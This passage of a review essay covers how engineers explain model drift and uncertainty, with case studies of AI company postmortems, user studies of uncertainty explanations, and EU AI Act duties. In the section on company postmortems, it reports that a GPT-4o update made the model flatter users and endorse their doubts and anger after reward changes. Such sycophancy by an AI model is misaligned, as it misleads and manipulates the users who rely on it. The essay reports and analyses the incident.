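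Leest and colleagues propose a solution that needs information from outside the model's inputs, such as whether each user matched a listening record, when a table was last updated and which tables supply each feature. With this information, an engineer can reproduce the fault on old labelled data and measure the damage. In tests with simulated faults, accounting for both causes generally gave better estimates, but the method can separate them only where engineers have instrumented the pipeline. Measuring the damage also helps engineers decide what to repair first, since losing a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while slightly outdated values in another column may do serious harm.

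### Models that change their own data

A model can cause the drift that its developers are trying to explain. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on such performative predictions. The usual way to assess a model in this situation is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ are the model's parameters, ℓ is its loss, and D(θ) is the data distribution that arises once the model is in use. Because D depends on θ, replacing the model can itself cause drift.

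One of their examples is a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, and follows up those at high risk. If the model gives a group of patients a 40% chance of returning and the follow-up halves it, the new records will show a return rate of only 20%. Better treatment could produce the same records. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will give such patients lower risk scores, the hospital may stop following them up, and the rate may climb back to 40%. Recording who received a follow-up would help identify the cause. Following up a random half of the patients with similar scores would measure the effect directly, though the hospital would have to justify leaving out the other half.

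Some predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw life-saving treatment. In these cases the model's apparent accuracy can stay the same or improve, so monitoring may never raise an alarm.

### How AI companies traced changes in their models

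Users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company balanced traffic then raised the share of affected requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token.

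Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports prompted the investigation, but the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and engineers had no clear way to connect the reports to recent changes. Even when complaints surged on the day of the traffic change, nobody connected the two at first. The engineers traced the compiler fault to the specialised chips by writing a small test program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never managed to reproduce this fault on Sonnet 4, so they don't know whether it affected that model, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

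The postmortem mentions no attributions or other explanation methods. Describing how users' questions had changed would not have helped, because the questions weren't the cause. Comparing complaints across server types might have exposed the routing error, but only if the data had included the server type.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave a more complicated account, which it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes may have weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

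The evidence that the update caused the behaviour is strong, because the behaviour appeared with it and OpenAI could compare it with the previous version. The evidence that any particular change within the update was responsible is much weaker. To find out how much the ratings mattered, OpenAI would have to train a version without them, and neither account describes such an experiment. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. The best warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it despite their concerns.

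Experiments played a larger part in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another apparent decline, this time in its coding tool, and again there were three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The company had also added an instruction to keep messages short. Engineers identified the effect of the instruction by deleting lines from the prompt and rerunning a broad set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A company that controls the software can make such a change and measure the result, which causal attribution tries to estimate from records.

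None of the three changes altered the model's weights, so comparing its internals with those of an earlier version would have missed them. The idle-session bug was also hard to reproduce because two unrelated changes hid it in Anthropic's own tests. Even experiments can give the wrong answer if the test system differs from the one customers use.

### Narrowing the search

Researchers who develop explanations of drift can reply that an explanation can be useful without proving a cause, because engineers can use it to decide where to look. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a good example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and it spread further in later models. OpenAI grouped the answers by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about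 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

Like breakdowns that assign drift to subgroups, this one showed where the drift occurred but couldn't show why the personality mattered. It did lead engineers to examine the training rewards. They compared answers to the same task with and without goblins or gremlins, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for answers with the creatures in 76.2% of datasets. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the nerdy prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to answers without the prompt.

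The evidence for that last step is weaker, since another influence could have raised both rates. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but gives no figures from a model trained after these changes. Still, the breakdown narrowed the search from all of training to one suspect reward, which engineers could then test.

How much time an explanation saves depends on how often it lists the real cause. If 40 changes could have caused a drift and each takes a day to test, testing them in random order takes 20.5 days on average. If an explanation lists five changes to test first, and the real cause is among them 80% of the time, the average falls to 7 days. If the real cause is among them only 10% of the time, the average is 21 days, slightly longer than with no explanation. Developers could measure this rate by recording incidents with confirmed causes and checking how often the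 explanation would have listed the right one. They should include faults in servers and pipelines, because a method that uses only the model's inputs can't list those as causes.

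## Whether the explanations help the people who receive them

A loan officer who reads why a model is unsure about an applicant might like the explanation, get better at predicting when the model will be unsure, or make better loan decisions. She could like the explanation without learning anything from it, or learn when the model is unsure and still approve the wrong applicants. Researchers have seldom measured any of these three outcomes. Löfström and colleagues found that most of the 46 papers they reviewed overlook how people perceive and use the explanations.

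### What people prefer

Sun and colleagues asked 12 people to rank explanations of a language model's uncertainty about 40 claims. For each claim, one explanation came from a plain prompt and two came from the conflict-and-agreement method, one with steering of the model's attention and one without. The method's explanations took first place for overall quality 68% of the time and the plain prompt's 33%. Random rankings would give about the same result, because two of the three explanations came from the method. The evidence for the method is better on helpfulness, where it took first place 73% of the time, and on avoiding irrelevant or repetitive material (76%). Agreement between the raters was moderate to low.

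The steered version scored highest on the automatic test of faithfulness, but the raters slightly preferred the unsteered one overall. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering makes the text less fluent because it keeps the text close to the selected passages, some of which are fragments. A developer who chose between the two versions by rater preference would pick the one that scored lower on faithfulness.

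The raters did not compare the explanations with a simple percentage, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did, with 208 participants. Each participant assessed eight claims with the help of a language model, which gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could also open the two documents the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, produced with the conflict-and-agreement method. A second group read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the helpfulness of what they saw at 3.80, the second at 3.88 and the third at 3.32. Participants who read an explanation therefore gave higher ratings than those who saw only the percentage, but explanations of the uncertainty were rated no more helpful than explanations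 of the verdict.

Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing, and an example in the paper suggests why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, and the model classified the claim as false with 31% certainty. One document contained a sentence denying that a professor had said this. The explanation cited that sentence as contradicting the claim, then cited a fragment of the same sentence as agreeing with it.

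### Predicting when the model will be unsure

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE's counterfactuals help people predict a network's uncertainty. Participants saw one case the network was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. In one question, the uncertain case was a man under 25 who had reoffended and had one previous conviction. The certain case was a man of a different race, also under 25, with a clean record. The new case also had a clean record but was of a third race, so participants had to judge whether race affected the network's certainty.

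The researchers compared four ways of providing the certain case:

| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Choice by other people | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 61.7% |
| One step along the slope of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version and answered 18 questions, half about law school results and half about reoffending, so each percentage comes from 180 answers by only ten people. The statistical tests strongly favoured CLUE. These tests require independent answers, and Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not have been independent, but argue that the p-values were low enough to be convincing anyway. A lead of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. However, the students were stand-ins for professional developers, and the result may not apply to loan officers.

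Antorán and colleagues also conclude that linear explanations, which use the slope, mislead people, who did worse with them than with random examples. This conclusion is less certain because the difference is 16 answers out of 180, or about 1.7 standard errors even if every answer was independent.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study with 180 online workers. Its counterfactuals change the model's confidence without changing its prediction. For example, the model predicts that a man in a service job earns less than $50,000, with a confidence score of 57.8%. The explanation shows that the score would fall to 30.1% if he were a manager. Participants had to pick which of three people's incomes the model was most confident about. Those who saw counterfactuals, in a table or a graph, did better than those who saw no explanation.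 The result was the same for a second model, which predicted whether employees would leave their jobs.

The comparison favored the explanations, because they could contain the answer, while the control group had no information about the model's confidence. In the paper's example, the table gives the confidence scores for service, skilled and managerial jobs, and the question is about people in those three jobs.

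Participants also had trouble generalising from examples. One had to say which of three employees the model was most confident would leave. The employees' daily pay rates were 200, 201 and 247. The participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, a rate at which the explanation had shown high confidence. But the model's confidence rose as pay fell, so the correct answer was 200. A graph made such trends easier to see, although many people were unwilling to extend a trend beyond the values on the graph.

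The explanations also increased trust in the model. Le and colleagues did not test whether this trust was justified, and left the effect on decisions to future work.

### Whether people make better decisions

Earlier experiments gave little reason to expect explanations to improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations. Their decisions did not improve, because they did poorly on the same cases as the AI. In another experiment, explanations encouraged people to accept recommendations but improved their performance no more than confidence scores alone did. Hedged wording has also led people to accept fewer answers without improving their own accuracy.

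The explanations in those experiments were mostly about predictions. Warren and colleagues provide the most direct test of explaining uncertainty. For each claim, participants either used the model's verdict or said that more research was needed. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Verdict and number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
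| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The three groups made good decisions, meaning they used a right verdict or declined a wrong one, 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the verdict, right or wrong, or on their confidence and trust. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. They also edited explanations that left out required information, so a working system's explanations might do worse.

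The explanations did make participants much less likely to open all the documents when checking the model. Warren and colleagues suggest that reading the documents made up for having no explanation. If so, explanations might help more when the evidence is unavailable or too long to read, which this study didn't test. Sun, whose thesis includes the study, adds that people used the model's verdict less often when they relied on the documents. But people who distrusted the model also tended to use the documents more, so reading them may not be why people were cautious.

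*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similar effect on checking in a large experiment with a language model. When the display showed uncertainty for relations in the answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors. Uncertainty attributions may have the same problem, because they also mark the parts of an input or answer where the uncertainty lies.

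More agreement with the AI would help if people were ignoring good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a task on which people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. They would have been right about 76% of the time if they had always accepted it. Adding an explanation did not raise their accuracy further, although they became more confident.

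Showing a forecast's uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions, as it did in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore participants' confidence. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for measuring decisions, and the drop does not show that their decisions got worse.

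### More confidence in a wrong answer

In a study of medical experts by Wang and colleagues, an explanation sometimes increased confidence in a mistake. For each of nine pictures of blood cells, five experts saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty score, said how far they agreed, and then saw which parts of the picture the uncertainty came from. The model was wrong about six of the pictures, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to these.

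Wang and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty score is not enough to prevent overreliance. But every group had the scores, so the study can't show how much they helped. The scores may have encouraged some of the agreement with the six wrong predictions, since three of those had low uncertainty scores.

After seeing the explanations, the experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for the three wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four of the 15 responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong answer, each time giving the reason that the explanation matched their own doubts about the picture. An explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing by identifying what is difficult about the case.

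The experts also had to say whether the explanation had changed their confidence, which may have prompted some to report a change. A better test would show the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the experts and compare the two groups' final diagnoses.

### Showing or suppressing uncertain features

A model's inputs can be uncertain, for example because a sensor is noisy. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compared ways of handling this when explaining a model's wine-quality score. One version showed a range around each feature's attribution. Another reduced the attributions of uncertain features and increased those of others. In one case, the alcohol measurement was uncertain by 1 percentage point, so its attribution fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while that of sulphur dioxide rose from 0.9 to 1.4. A third version showed ranges around the adjusted attributions.

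Showing the ranges made people slower and did not increase their trust. Suppressing the uncertain features raised trust and ratings of helpfulness. Wang, Zhang and Lim also report better decisions with suppression, but when they ranked the versions by decision quality, no version differed significantly from the next. They had chosen wines for which the model's predictions were good, so the study can't show whether suppression would also make people trust a bad prediction.

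Interviews with other participants suggest how both approaches could go wrong. One woman believed that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its score, but the model's attribution was −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took the range to mean that she could add a point to her own estimate. Another participant, who saw suppressed attributions with ranges, said she no longer had to consider measurement uncertainty because the system had already accounted for it.

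### Teams that monitor models

For drift, the most important outcome is how quickly a team finds and fixes the fault, and there appears to be no controlled evidence on whether explanations speed this up. Hinder, Budhathoki, Mougan, Bewley and their colleagues tested their methods on data but did not compare teams with and without the explanations. Google's alert about its recommendation model directed engineers to the right feature, but nobody knows how long they would have taken without it.

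A company could test whether explanations help its engineers by planting faults in copies of a system and asking the engineers to repair them. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would learn only that the model's average prediction had changed, and the other half would also see an explanation. The company could then compare how long each group's repairs took and how many wrong fixes each group tried. Some of the faults should be server errors, because engineers who see a plausible list of features might neglect the server logs. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study similarly checked less when they had an explanation.

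### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some systems to provide explanations, whether or not those explanations improve decisions. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly, watch for unexpected performance and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 86, people harmed by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

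None of these articles requires a reason for the model's uncertainty, or even an uncertainty score for each prediction. A bank could tell an applicant which factors led to a refusal without saying that the model had been close to 50%. A provider could still use explanations of uncertainty to help meet the duties on interpretation and oversight. The studies by Warren and by Wang and colleagues suggest that the provider should first check whether these explanations reduce overreliance.

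The Act covers changes after deployment in more detail. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the law. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it. Under Article 20, a provider that learns the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes. This is close to a duty to explain drift, but it applies only when the drift creates such a risk, and the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

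Most of this does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.
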